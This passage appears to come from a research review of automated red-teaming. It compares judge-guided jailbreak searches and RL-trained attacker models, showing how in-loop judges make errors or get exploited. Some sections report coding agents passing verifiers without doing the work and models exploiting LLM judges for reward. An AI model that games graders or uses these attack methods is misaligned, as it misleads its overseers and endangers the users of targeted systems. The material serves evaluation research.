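A score for the latest reply can also mislead the attacker in a multi-turn attack. Two conversations may both score 0 so far, even though the target keeps refusing in one of them. In the other, it has accepted a premise that will lead to a failure two turns later. *Value Probes* therefore ranks conversations by what is likely to happen next.

The study uses a value function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. If r_t is the judge's score at turn t, the value of a conversation with a single continuation is

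$$V_t=r_t+0.9\,V_{t+1}.$$

At the last turn, the value equals the score. If the only non-zero score is a 1 at the end, the turn before it has a value of 0.9, and the turn three steps before has 0.73. A linear probe learns to estimate these values from the target's internal activations, so it can give a conversation a high value before the behaviour appears. Another version uses a forecast that Claude Opus 4.8 makes from the text alone.

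The attacker extends four conversations at a time, proposing two continuations for each, and the program keeps four of the eight. In one arm the program chooses the four at random, which separates the value of exploring several branches from the value of ranking them. The comparison also includes Petri, an auditing tool that lets the attacker decide when to go back and try something else, run with the same token budget. Each figure is a judge's highest score during an audit, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 18 behaviours such as sycophancy and blackmail.

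| How the search chooses conversations | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri: the attacker decides | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8's forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Beam search, probe for the best continuation | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from exploring several branches. Choosing among them at random beat Petri by 0.15 to 0.24, and ranking them by the probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. Both gains were larger than their margins at every model size. Claude's forecast also helped on the two smaller models, but its gain of 0.04 on the largest was within its margin of 0.07. In TAP's ablations too, removing branching hurt performance far more than removing the finer scores.

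How much forecasting adds over an ordinary score of what the target has done so far is unknown, because no arm of the experiment ranks conversations by such a score. Claude's forecasts required 288 extra model calls per audit. The probes did about as well with much less compute, but they need access to the target's activations, which the forecasts don't.

### When a finer score helps

There is better evidence that finer scores help a program choose between attempts than that they help an attacker that reads them next to the target's reply. Even for programs, the benefit seems moderate. *MT-JailBench* swapped the parts of five multi-turn attacks one at a time and found that the component that writes the prompts accounted for most of the variation in success. The components that revise failed prompts and decide when to retry, which use the judge's verdict most, made a smaller difference.

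Some attacks depend heavily on the score because they use it to measure progress. X-Teaming, for example, keeps revising a message until its score exceeds the best so far or the attempts run out. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a defence that rewords the target's replies to look more harmful to a judge without changing their meaning. Rewording just the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success against GPT-4o. After an inflated early score, real progress may not score high enough to count as an improvement. But the attacker also reads the reworded reply, so the inflated score may not explain the whole effect.

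In a second test, Gong and colleagues left the replies unchanged but let X-Teaming move on from some turns that hadn't raised the score. The attack succeeded less often as they allowed more of these turns. They take this as evidence that X-Teaming needs a reliable series of improvements, but moving on also meant fewer revisions, and so fewer attempts.

A graded score can also serve as a training reward, because an attacker that rarely succeeds learns almost nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), changing the reward from pass or fail to a score from 0 to 10 raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 82% to 88% and cut the average number of turns to a success from 3.1 to 2.5. The test would have to include about 270 requests for the 6-point gain to exceed its 95% margin of error. A reward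 based on the model's attention reached 96%, so the judge's score left out some useful information.

An attacker can gain the most from the judge's score when it can't see the target's reply, because the score may be its only indication of progress. This happens when a filter withholds the reply or the attacker can't read the medium it comes in.

The score also has to differ between failed attempts. In R3, the judge's risk score worked mainly as a threshold, which suggests that extra levels above it would have added little. A tester can check the logs for tied scores before paying for a better judge. If nearly every failed attempt gets a 1, a scale from 1 to 100 may still leave them tied, and a token-probability loss or a written diagnosis is more likely to distinguish them.

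## When the judge is wrong or the attacker exploits it

The judge scores many replies for each behaviour, and the search usually stops at the first one the judge flags. A single false positive can therefore end the search and record a failed attack as a success.

Before choosing PAIR's judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, then compared six candidate judges against the experts' majority vote. A false positive is a failed attack that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

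| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 trojan-detection contest | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule-based check | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard, although it missed nearly half the jailbreaks, because they considered false positives the worse error. They describe its false-positive rate as the lowest, but BERT's was lower. All the percentages fit a set of 57 failed attacks and 43 jailbreaks, so Llama Guard's 7% false-positive rate represents four mistakes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%.

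### How a search multiplies errors

Suppose that every failed attempt has an independent 7% chance of fooling the judge. The chance that at least one of 20 failed attempts does so is

$$1-0.93^{20}\approx 0.77.$$

With GPT-4's rate of 16%, it would be 97%.

PAIR's results show that real errors are not independent in this way. Against Claude 2, PAIR found no jailbreaks with up to 90 prompts for each of 100 behaviours, so Llama Guard must have flagged none of roughly 9,000 replies. Independent errors at a rate of 7% would have produced a false success on almost every behaviour.

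The errors are correlated because they depend on what the target writes. A judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success, but it may often make that mistake with a reply that sounds sinister and contains nothing useful, and some behaviours elicit many such replies. If a judge errs on 35% of failed attempts for a fifth of the behaviours and never on the rest, its average error rate is still 7%, but after 20 attempts only about 20% of the behaviours have a false success, rather than 77%. *ATTCK-R* (2026) makes the similar point that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with the same structure. Such errors don't average out in a larger test because they recur on the same behaviours.

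The damage also depends on how often the attack really works. Let s be the chance that one attempt truly succeeds, m the share of successes that the judge misses and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If these stay constant, the first flagged reply is genuine with probability

$$\frac{s(1-m)}{s(1-m)+(1-s)f}.$$

With Llama Guard's error rates in PAIR's test, 65% of the attempts the judge marks as successful really are if one attempt in five succeeds, but only 7% are if one in a hundred does. A judge that was good enough for the weak targets of 2023 may therefore be useless on a robust target, where almost every attempt fails.

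### Judges under attack

Newer judges are not reliably better. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a group of evaluator models wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless replies and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. At that false-positive rate, a target that gave only harmless replies would appear to fail more than a third of the time. A single person labelled most of the reference set, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found much lower false-positive rates, 5.8% and 3.9% on two datasets, for an evaluator that breaks the assessment into parts instead of asking for one verdict.

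Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied how judges perform under attack. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the four judges were right only 51–59% of the time.

The coin flip in the title applies to a difficult selection of replies. People labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals that judges handle well. But flagged replies are exactly the ones at which a search stops, so this is the selection that matters for a red team. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the flagged replies harmless, or 78%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its description of the labels fits the counts.)

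Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge more chances to err than any other attack in the study. In one comparison it had the highest ASR until Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. It then had the lowest. This correction is rough, because precision is measured on single replies, while ASR counts a behaviour as a success if any reply to it was harmful. If each flagged reply has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five flagged replies have a 71% chance of including at least one that is. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

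Attacks guided by a judge may also produce replies that are harder to judge. GCG searches for strings of tokens that make compliance more likely, and GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's score to the same search. Schwinn and colleagues measured how well scores from a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies by Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. We would expect a drop like this if the attack exploited a judge, but the result covers only one judge and one target model.

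A judge that samples its answers can also contradict itself on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, used two Llama Guard models to score several attacks, including PAIR and TAP. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. When they turned off the judge's random sampling, the number of verdicts made no difference. Both remedies still allow errors, since a judge without randomness repeats its mistakes and the ten-verdict rule discards real successes along with false ones. A judge that recognises a particular jailbreak 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

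### Corrupting the feedback on purpose

D-Judge, the rewording defence by Gong and colleagues, is in effect an experiment in false feedback. The full version rewords every reply and uses a second model to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues measured success on the target's original reply when the attack ended, so inflated scores couldn't raise the attack success rate.

| Attack | ASR without D-Judge | ASR with D-Judge |
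|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| X-Teaming, judge warned about rewording | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| X-Teaming, no early stopping | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| X-Teaming, rewording that lowers scores | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| PAIR | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| TAP | 80.2% | 36.0% |

Warning the judge didn't help the attacker at all. Early stopping explains only part of the fall in X-Teaming's ASR. An inflated top score ends the search before any attack has succeeded, but ASR still fell by 42 points when the search continued, compared with 56 when it stopped. Much of that 42-point loss probably comes from X-Teaming's rule that each new score must beat the best so far.

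D-Judge shows that X-Teaming depends on feedback that isn't misleading, but not that it needs a finely graded score. This is compatible with TAP's ablation, where replacing GPT-4's graded scores with pass-or-fail ones didn't hurt performance, because those scores were coarse but not deliberately false. When scores are tied, a program chooses arbitrarily among attempts that may all be reasonable, while false scores make it stop too early or keep the wrong attempts.

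The attacker also reads the reworded text, which could have its own effect apart from that of the false scores. An experiment could separate the two effects by sending the reworded reply only to the judge and the original to the attacker, then swapping them.

D-Judge's effect also depended on the choice of judge. In a further test of X-Teaming with a 4-point scale, D-Judge cut ASR from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. Crescendo's ASR fell from 81.8% to 12.0%. However, Gong and colleagues used the same score-based rules for retrying and moving on in all five of their multi-turn attacks, so this drop may overstate how much the original Crescendo depends on its judge.

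This result should worry a red team. GPT-4o was as easy to persuade as before, yet the measured ASR fell by about three-quarters because the attacker was misled. An unreliable in-loop judge could accidentally make a vulnerable model look robust in the same way. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop an attacker who prepares prompts on other models first.

### Attackers that know the grader

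An attacker can also find and exploit a judge's weaknesses. In PAIR, it can influence the judge directly, because the judge reads the attacker's prompt as well as the target's reply. In other systems, it can ask the target to answer in a form that tends to score well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this outside red-teaming, in a system that automatically improves an agent's instructions. The optimiser detected that a judge gave certain terms heavy weight, and made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the passage added nothing of substance. A red-teaming attacker that reads its judge's comments gets similar clues about what the judge rewards.

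Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested what an attacker gains from seeing the grader. Their graders, called verifiers, are programs that check whether a coding agent has completed a task. In an audit of 1,968 tasks, frontier models that saw only the task description found ways to pass 323 of them without doing the work.

Zhong and colleagues repaired such verifiers using a loop in which a hacker model looks for a way to cheat, a fixer model patches the verifier, and a legitimate solution is run to make sure it still passes. They ran the loop with hackers that could read the verifier's source code and with hackers that couldn't. They then attacked the repaired verifiers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that couldn't see the code and either received a description of a known exploit or had to find its own.

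| Hacker used during repair | KernelBench, known exploits | KernelBench, own exploits | Terminal Bench, known exploits | Terminal Bench, own exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% |
| Blind | 52% | 20% | – | – |
| Reads the code | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% |
| Blind, repairs shared between tasks | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% |
| Reads the code, repairs shared | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% |

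Hackers that could read the code led to better repairs in every matched comparison except one, where both versions reached 0%. A failed search does not prove that a verifier is safe. On KernelBench, which rewards fast programs, the blind hacker without shared repairs had stopped finding exploits by the second iteration, so the loop classified the verifier as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then used its own exploits to cheat the verifier 61% of the time, exactly as often as before the repairs.

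An attacker that can read the grader's code can target a particular line of it. For example, KernelBench divides the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program, and a hacker that had read this formula slowed down the reference. Hackers with access to the code used this trick twice, while none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did. We can't compare the rates without knowing how many attempts the informed hackers made.

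Better repairs also rejected more honest attempts. On Terminal Bench, the most effective set-up lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 79.2% to 64.8%. On KernelBench, the final verifier rejected every honest solution until Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of its checks. A better verifier can't close some gaps. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

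Zhong and colleagues wanted their hackers to beat the grader because they were testing the grader. When the test is of a target language model instead, an attacker that beats the grader has wasted its effort, so access to the grader's rubric, which is useful in a test of the grader, becomes harmful.

A judge's error rate alone doesn't predict which weakness a model will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted several worthless answers in a small model's training data, then trained it on maths problems with an LLM judge as its only reward. For each planted answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited any of these answers, it first exploited the one with the highest product. The answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A red team should therefore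 test its judge on the kinds of replies its own attack produces. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where genuine successes are rare, as they are against a robust target.

### Wins for the wrong reason

A judge sometimes notices that something went wrong but credits the attacker with the wrong thing. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, examines two such errors using an attacker trained against safeguards for financial services.

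In one of their tasks, the attacker has to disguise a given piece of personal information so that a detector misses it. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector finds nothing and the attack appears to succeed. Their training loop therefore checks that the exact value is in the text before giving a reward. Requiring an exact match can also reject a legitimate disguise, so they tried several models as more flexible checkers. Jev, the model that JSB uses as its judge, did best on the attacker's own texts. It missed the value in 3.0% of the texts that contained it and reported it in 2.5% of those that didn't.

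The other error came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged whether replies broke a particular policy. The researchers found 274 supposed wins where the judge's explanation suggested that the target had done something else wrong. One researcher reviewed all 274 and confirmed that none had achieved the objective. The team picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so the number doesn't show how common the error is.

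Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81%. But it is a stricter judge in general, and it also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in the wider set of recorded replies. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 53% of replies at first and on 92% after training on Opus's verdicts, but it may also have learned to repeat Opus's mistakes. The researchers didn't test whether a more accurate judge would change what the attacker learns.

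### What a held-out judge can and can't fix

A search succeeds when the in-loop judge flags a reply. Asking the same judge again adds nothing except perhaps random variation, so a separate judge has to confirm the result. The attacker must not see the separate judge's verdicts. In *ADVERSA* (2026), for example, a panel scores every reply, but the attacker never receives the scores.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how much a second review can reduce the number of attacks counted as successful. A fast scorer steered and stopped the attacks, and five models from different families then reviewed the replies it had flagged. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful. The table gives the share of flagged successes that the review confirmed for PAIR, TAP and PAP (an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques).

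| Target | PAIR | PAP | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.6% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 71.8% | 93.8% |

If the panel was right, the in-loop scorer overstated PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than six and TAP's by a factor of less than two, so it could also have distorted a comparison between the two attacks. But the panel may have been too strict. One member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the attempts harmful, while the others rated 58–67% harmful. When Gemini did not rate an attempt harmful, the panel counted it as harmful only if the other four members all did.

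A held-out judge helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the in-loop judge. In the earlier example, the target resists 100 behaviours, but the in-loop judge reports false successes on 77 of them. A held-out judge with an independent error rate of 7% would pass about five of those 77. If it shared 70% of the first judge's mistakes, it would pass 54. The second figure may be closer to reality. When Schwinn and colleagues selected replies that all the other judges had got wrong, three of their four judges were right only 17–30% of the time. They also found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding more judges to a panel doesn't reliably fix this.

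A held-out judge can't repair the search either. If the in-loop judge stops the search at a false success, the held-out judge can reject that result but can't determine whether the next attempt would have worked. Resuming the search after each rejection would make the held-out judge part of the loop, where its own errors would accumulate. A better approach is to use the whole budget, save a fixed number of flagged replies for each behaviour, and have the held-out judge assess them once. With D-Judge, even a perfect final judge would have reported a low ASR, because the attack had been misdirected long before the final reply.

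Developers can also overfit to a held-out judge by repeatedly choosing the attack that scores best on it. Tuning the judge carries a similar risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

Human labels are the remaining check. Labeling a random sample of 100 final successes is enough to estimate the share that are genuine to within about 10 percentage points. People should also label some rejected replies, since Llama Guard rejected nearly half of the real jailbreaks in PAIR's test.

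## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker that reads its feedback has to interpret it on the spot, which weak models often do badly. Reinforcement learning delivers the feedback by another route. A program turns the judge's verdict into a number, the reward, and adjusts the attacker's weights so that messages like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. The attacker never reads the number, and the change carries over to every goal it works on later. (Red-TTT, which resets its weights for each behaviour, is an exception.)

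### How a reward changes the attacker

In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a policy: given what it can see, it assigns a probability to every message it could write. Training samples messages from the policy, sends them to a target and scores the results. A raw score means little on its own, since 0.3 may be excellent for a hard goal and poor for an easy one. Most of the attackers below therefore use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same goal. If attempt i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

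$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each change and a penalty for moving far from the original model keep one lucky group from having too much influence.

Here are some possible results for a group of four attempts:

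| Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.1025 | 0.004 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

When every attempt fails, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* then sets the advantage to zero, so the group has no effect on the weights. On hard goals this happens most of the time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all four attempts in a group fail 96% of the time, and all 32 in a larger group fail 72% of the time. With a 20% chance, those figures fall to 41% and less than 0.1%.

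One remedy is to start with easier goals or a weaker target, so that some attempts succeed. Another is a graded reward, as in the third row, which lets the attacker learn from near misses. But dividing by the spread magnifies small differences. In the fourth row, a difference of 0.01, which may only be noise in the judge, produces the same advantages as a real success among three failures.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* grades both the target's replies and the attacker's own prompts, and trains first on single messages and then on conversations. One of its attackers, built on the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, initially tended to abandon the task while reasoning and succeeded on only 0.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1. A third reward, for concise reasoning that stayed committed to the task, began near zero but rose after about ten training steps. After training, the attacker succeeded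 on 71% of the goals with a single message. The experiment did not include a run without the extra rewards, so we can't tell whether the attacker needed them.

Training with a reward makes a model better at attacking, not just more willing. In conversations with GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 60% of HarmBench goals before training and 91% after. A version with its refusals removed by another method reached 55%. All three versions had the same role and could read the target's replies.

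### What the attacker sees in training and in use

An attacker's reward can depend on things it never sees. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that writes a single message and sees no replies, though its reward depends on what the target wrote. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduces DialTree, an attacker that reads the conversation before each message. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) divides the attacker into a part that chooses an approach and a part that writes.

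| Attacker | What it reads when deployed | What determined its reward |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The goal, a specific example and a suggested disguise | A judge's verdict on the reply, using a rubric for that goal |
| SEMA | The goal | A graded score for the last reply |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, multi-turn version | The goal, a strategy and the conversation so far | Graded scores for each reply and for the prompts |
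| DialTree | The goal, its own earlier reasoning and the conversation so far | Whether a guard model flagged any reply |
| Hierarchical attacker | The conversation so far; the planner also reads the goal | A guard model's harm scores for the reply and the attacker's message |

After training, these attackers need a judge only to decide when to stop or to measure the result. A multi-turn attacker can still adapt to the target's replies, but a single-turn attacker can use only what it learned in training.

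### DialTree

Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 397 example conversations, because otherwise it often refused to attack. They then trained it on 500 goals against a small target, Llama-3.2-1B, whose weights stayed fixed. For each goal, the program grows a tree of conversations:

```
open conversations ← one empty conversation
repeat for up to 5 turns:
    for each open conversation:
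        attacker writes 4 alternatives, each with reasoning and a message
        discard alternatives with a missing part      # format pruning
        discard messages that have left the goal      # topic pruning
        target answers each remaining message
        close any conversation with a harmful reply
    keep at most 32 open conversations, chosen at random
reward each surviving conversation: 1 if any reply was harmful, else 0
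update the attacker from the group's advantages
```

The target sees neither the goal nor the attacker's reasoning. A guard model supplies the yes-or-no reward. The attacker has successes to learn from early on, partly because of the example conversations and the weak target. At first, about 60% of the conversations counted against the policy, so many still counted in its favor.

In the tests, the attacker held one conversation of up to five turns, without a tree, and GPT-4o acted as a held-out judge. The attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 targets, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the best competing method. On four of the targets, this lead shrank from 40 points with one attempt per goal to 21 with five.

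After training on example conversations, DialTree's attacker had an average success rate of 37.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it by 44.5 points to 81.5%. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 1.5% to 71%. The attacker could see the same information before and after reinforcement learning, so the gains came from that training rather than from seeing more during the attack.

Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using a smaller set-up with 200 goals and two alternatives per turn:

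| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DialTree | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| No format pruning | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| No topic pruning | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| No pruning of either kind | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| No tree, separate conversations | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |

Removing both kinds of pruning lowered performance by 25 points, more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone (10.7 and 6.8). The tree raised performance by 9.8 points. A likely reason is that two branches with the same opening make a more controlled comparison. If one succeeds and the other fails, their advantages push the probability of the shared opening in opposite directions, so more of the net change falls on the messages after the split.

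The smaller differences may be partly due to chance in training. When Guo and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the standard deviation on individual closed models ranged from 3 to 11 points. In another experiment, they varied the number of training goals, and success against GPT-4o was 54.5% with 100 goals, 77.5% with 200, 51.0% with 500 and 59.5% with 1,200. They suggest that extra goals may add noise, but differences this large could also come from variation between runs. In a wider test, the version with a tree matched or beat the one without on all ten targets. But all ten results come from the same two trained attackers, so a lucky training run could still explain them.

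DialTree also shows that a single reward doesn't identify which part of an output was at fault. Each of the attacker's outputs contains labels that separate its reasoning from its message. When a correctly labelled attack failed, its negative advantage applied to every token, including the labels, and the attacker gradually lost the ability to write them. Nearly all its conversations were malformed within 40 training steps, and the reward collapsed. Guo and colleagues fixed this by leaving the labels out of the update whenever the advantage was negative. A written comment could have distinguished the weak message from the correct format, whereas with a reward the designer has to build that distinction into the training program.

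Sparse feedback may also limit longer attacks. DialTree improved as the maximum conversation length rose from one turn to five but did slightly worse at seven. Guo and colleagues suspect that a single reward for the whole conversation comes too late at that length. *Learning to Attack and Defend* scores every turn separately, so a promising message can get credit even if the conversation later fails.

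### A rubric for every goal

DialTree's guard model detects familiar kinds of harmful content. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester describes, including goals that have no reliable detector during training. For each goal, the large model Qwen3-235B wrote five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, with "yes" meaning that the harmful goal had been reached. A judge answered these questions to produce the reward.

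The attacker was Qwen3-8B, trained on goals such as eliciting insults, threats and profanity. The reward was −0.2 for an output that the program couldn't parse, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed, and 1 for a success. This only partly solves the problem of groups with no successes. If three attacks fail and a fourth output is malformed, the three failed attacks get a positive advantage, so the attacker learns about formatting but nothing about attacking.

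In earlier experiments, rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 worked about equally well. This is unsurprising, because adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the advantage. Only the relative size of the gaps between rewards matters, and it is similar in the two schemes. The step from malformed to failed is a quarter of the step from failed to successful with these rewards, and a fifth in the other scheme.

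The attacker that scored best on validation data had an 85% success rate on the training goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model given the same detailed inputs. On unfamiliar goals, such as eliciting malware or code that relies on non-existent software packages, training raised the rate only from 21% to 29%. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38% on these goals but scored lower on the validation data.

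Attacks on familiar and unfamiliar goals were scored differently, which may explain some of the difference in results. For familiar goals, Padmakumar and colleagues used a larger judge with the same rubrics as in training. For unfamiliar goals, they used the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Many of these detectors look for fixed patterns, so an attacker that had learned to satisfy rubrics would have less of an advantage with them, even if its attacks were just as good.

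Some of the unfamiliar goals had a success rate of zero with and without training because the attacker's instructions were wrong. In one case, the detector looked for a Markdown image containing a particular kind of link, but the generated instructions didn't make clear that an image was required, so the attacker pursued a related goal that the detector would never count as a success. Rewards could not have corrected this error because these goals weren't part of training.

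Padmakumar and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B as the judge during training with the target judging its own replies by the rubric. The target was generally the better judge. The two judges are the same model when Qwen3-8B is the target, so the comparison rests on Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B. Both are larger than Qwen3-8B, and a larger judge might have done equally well without being the target. The attacker gets only a reward from the target, whereas in Kang and colleagues' experiments the target diagnosed the failure in words.

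### One detector as the reward

Before using rubrics, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector supplying the reward. Success rates usually rose, but the attacks were simpler and more of them exploited the detector. For the malware goal, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because no simple program can reliably tell malware from legitimate software. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script, which were enough to earn the reward. When its instructions included an example attack, it sometimes copied the example.

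With many goals and a rubric for each, they found no significant exploitation, and the attacks used the suggested examples and disguises more. They attribute this to the detailed inputs and varied rewards. But the number of goals, the inputs and the judge all changed at once, so the improvement doesn't show that a rubric is safer than a detector. A rubric-based attacker trained on the malware goal alone would be a fairer comparison. Judging the results with the same detector would hide the difference, since the detector accepts the vague requests too.

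### The hierarchical attacker

Belaire and colleagues handle delayed rewards by splitting the attacker into two policies. The high-level policy receives the goal and the conversation and selects a guide. In the main version, the guide is one of ten templates: eight personas and two kinds of follow-up question. The low-level policy receives the guide and the conversation and writes the message. Both policies learn by PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates future reward with a separate model, the critic, instead of comparing a group of attempts.

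At each turn, the reward is the harm score of the target's reply minus that of the attacker's message, so an innocent-looking message that draws a harmful reply scores highest. The program then divides the reward among the message's tokens by masking one or two influential tokens at a time and measuring how much the score changes. In an ablation, this worked better than dividing the reward equally or giving more of it to later tokens.

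Removing the guides had a much larger effect. Success within 30 messages fell from 97.0% to 35.0% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.5% to 12.5% against GPT-4o. Belaire and colleagues take this as evidence for planning at two levels. But they give the goal only to the high-level policy, and besides a strategy, the guides contain the topic and, in the published templates, the original question. Blanking the guides may therefore remove both the strategy and the goal from the writer's input. Testing the writer with the goal but no strategy would separate the two effects.

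They also compared a single-step setting, where the target sees only the latest message, with a full-conversation setting, where it sees everything said so far. The table shows success rates on HarmBench against Llama-3.1-8B, where an attack succeeds if any reply up to the limit is harmful. WildTeaming combines tactics taken from real users, and HARM is an earlier attacker fine-tuned on conversations.

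| Attack | Single-step, 5 messages | Full conversation, 5 messages | Single-step, 30 messages | Full conversation, 30 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attacker | 75.2% | 62.5% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| WildTeaming | 65.0% | 10.3% | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| PAIR | 38.8% | 22.6% | 93.0% | 52.5% |
| HARM | 10.2% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 22.0% |

With 30 messages, three of the four attacks look nearly perfect in the single-step setting, but the differences between them are clear in the full-conversation setting. Seeing the conversation history doesn't always help the target, however. HARM did better with five messages when the target could see the history, and so did the hierarchical attacker against GPT-5.4-mini, scoring 41.0% compared to 35.0%.

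This experiment mainly varies what the target sees. The hierarchical attacker reads the conversation in both settings, so its results don't measure the value of letting an attacker see replies. For the other attacks, Belaire and colleagues added the conversation to the attacker's input where the original method didn't use it, so what the attacker sees may have changed too.

They argue that hiding the history from the target makes attacks look stronger than they are. This criticism is fair when the real system is a chatbot that remembers the conversation. But someone with ordinary API access can start a new conversation for every message, as PAIR does, and then the single-step setting is the realistic one.

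### Separating what the attacker sees from how it learned

Most of these comparisons vary the training and leave the attacker's input alone.

| Comparison | Attacker's input | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DialTree before and after reinforcement learning | Same | Different |
| DialTree with and without the tree or pruning | Same | Different |
| General-purpose model before and after training | Same | Different |
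| Rubrics or a single detector as the reward | Different | Different |
| Hierarchical attacker with and without guides | Different | Unclear |
| Hierarchical attacker, single-step or full conversation | Same; the target's input differs | Unclear |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* or SEMA | Different | Different |

The last comparison comes closest to testing whether a trained attacker benefits from reading replies. Feng and colleagues had SEMA write its script in advance partly to make training easier, since the attacker then explores only possible scripts, not every combination of message and reply. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained an attacker that reads each reply before writing the next message, and compared it with a SEMA attacker built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B. Both attackers were trained on goals from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, not HarmBench.

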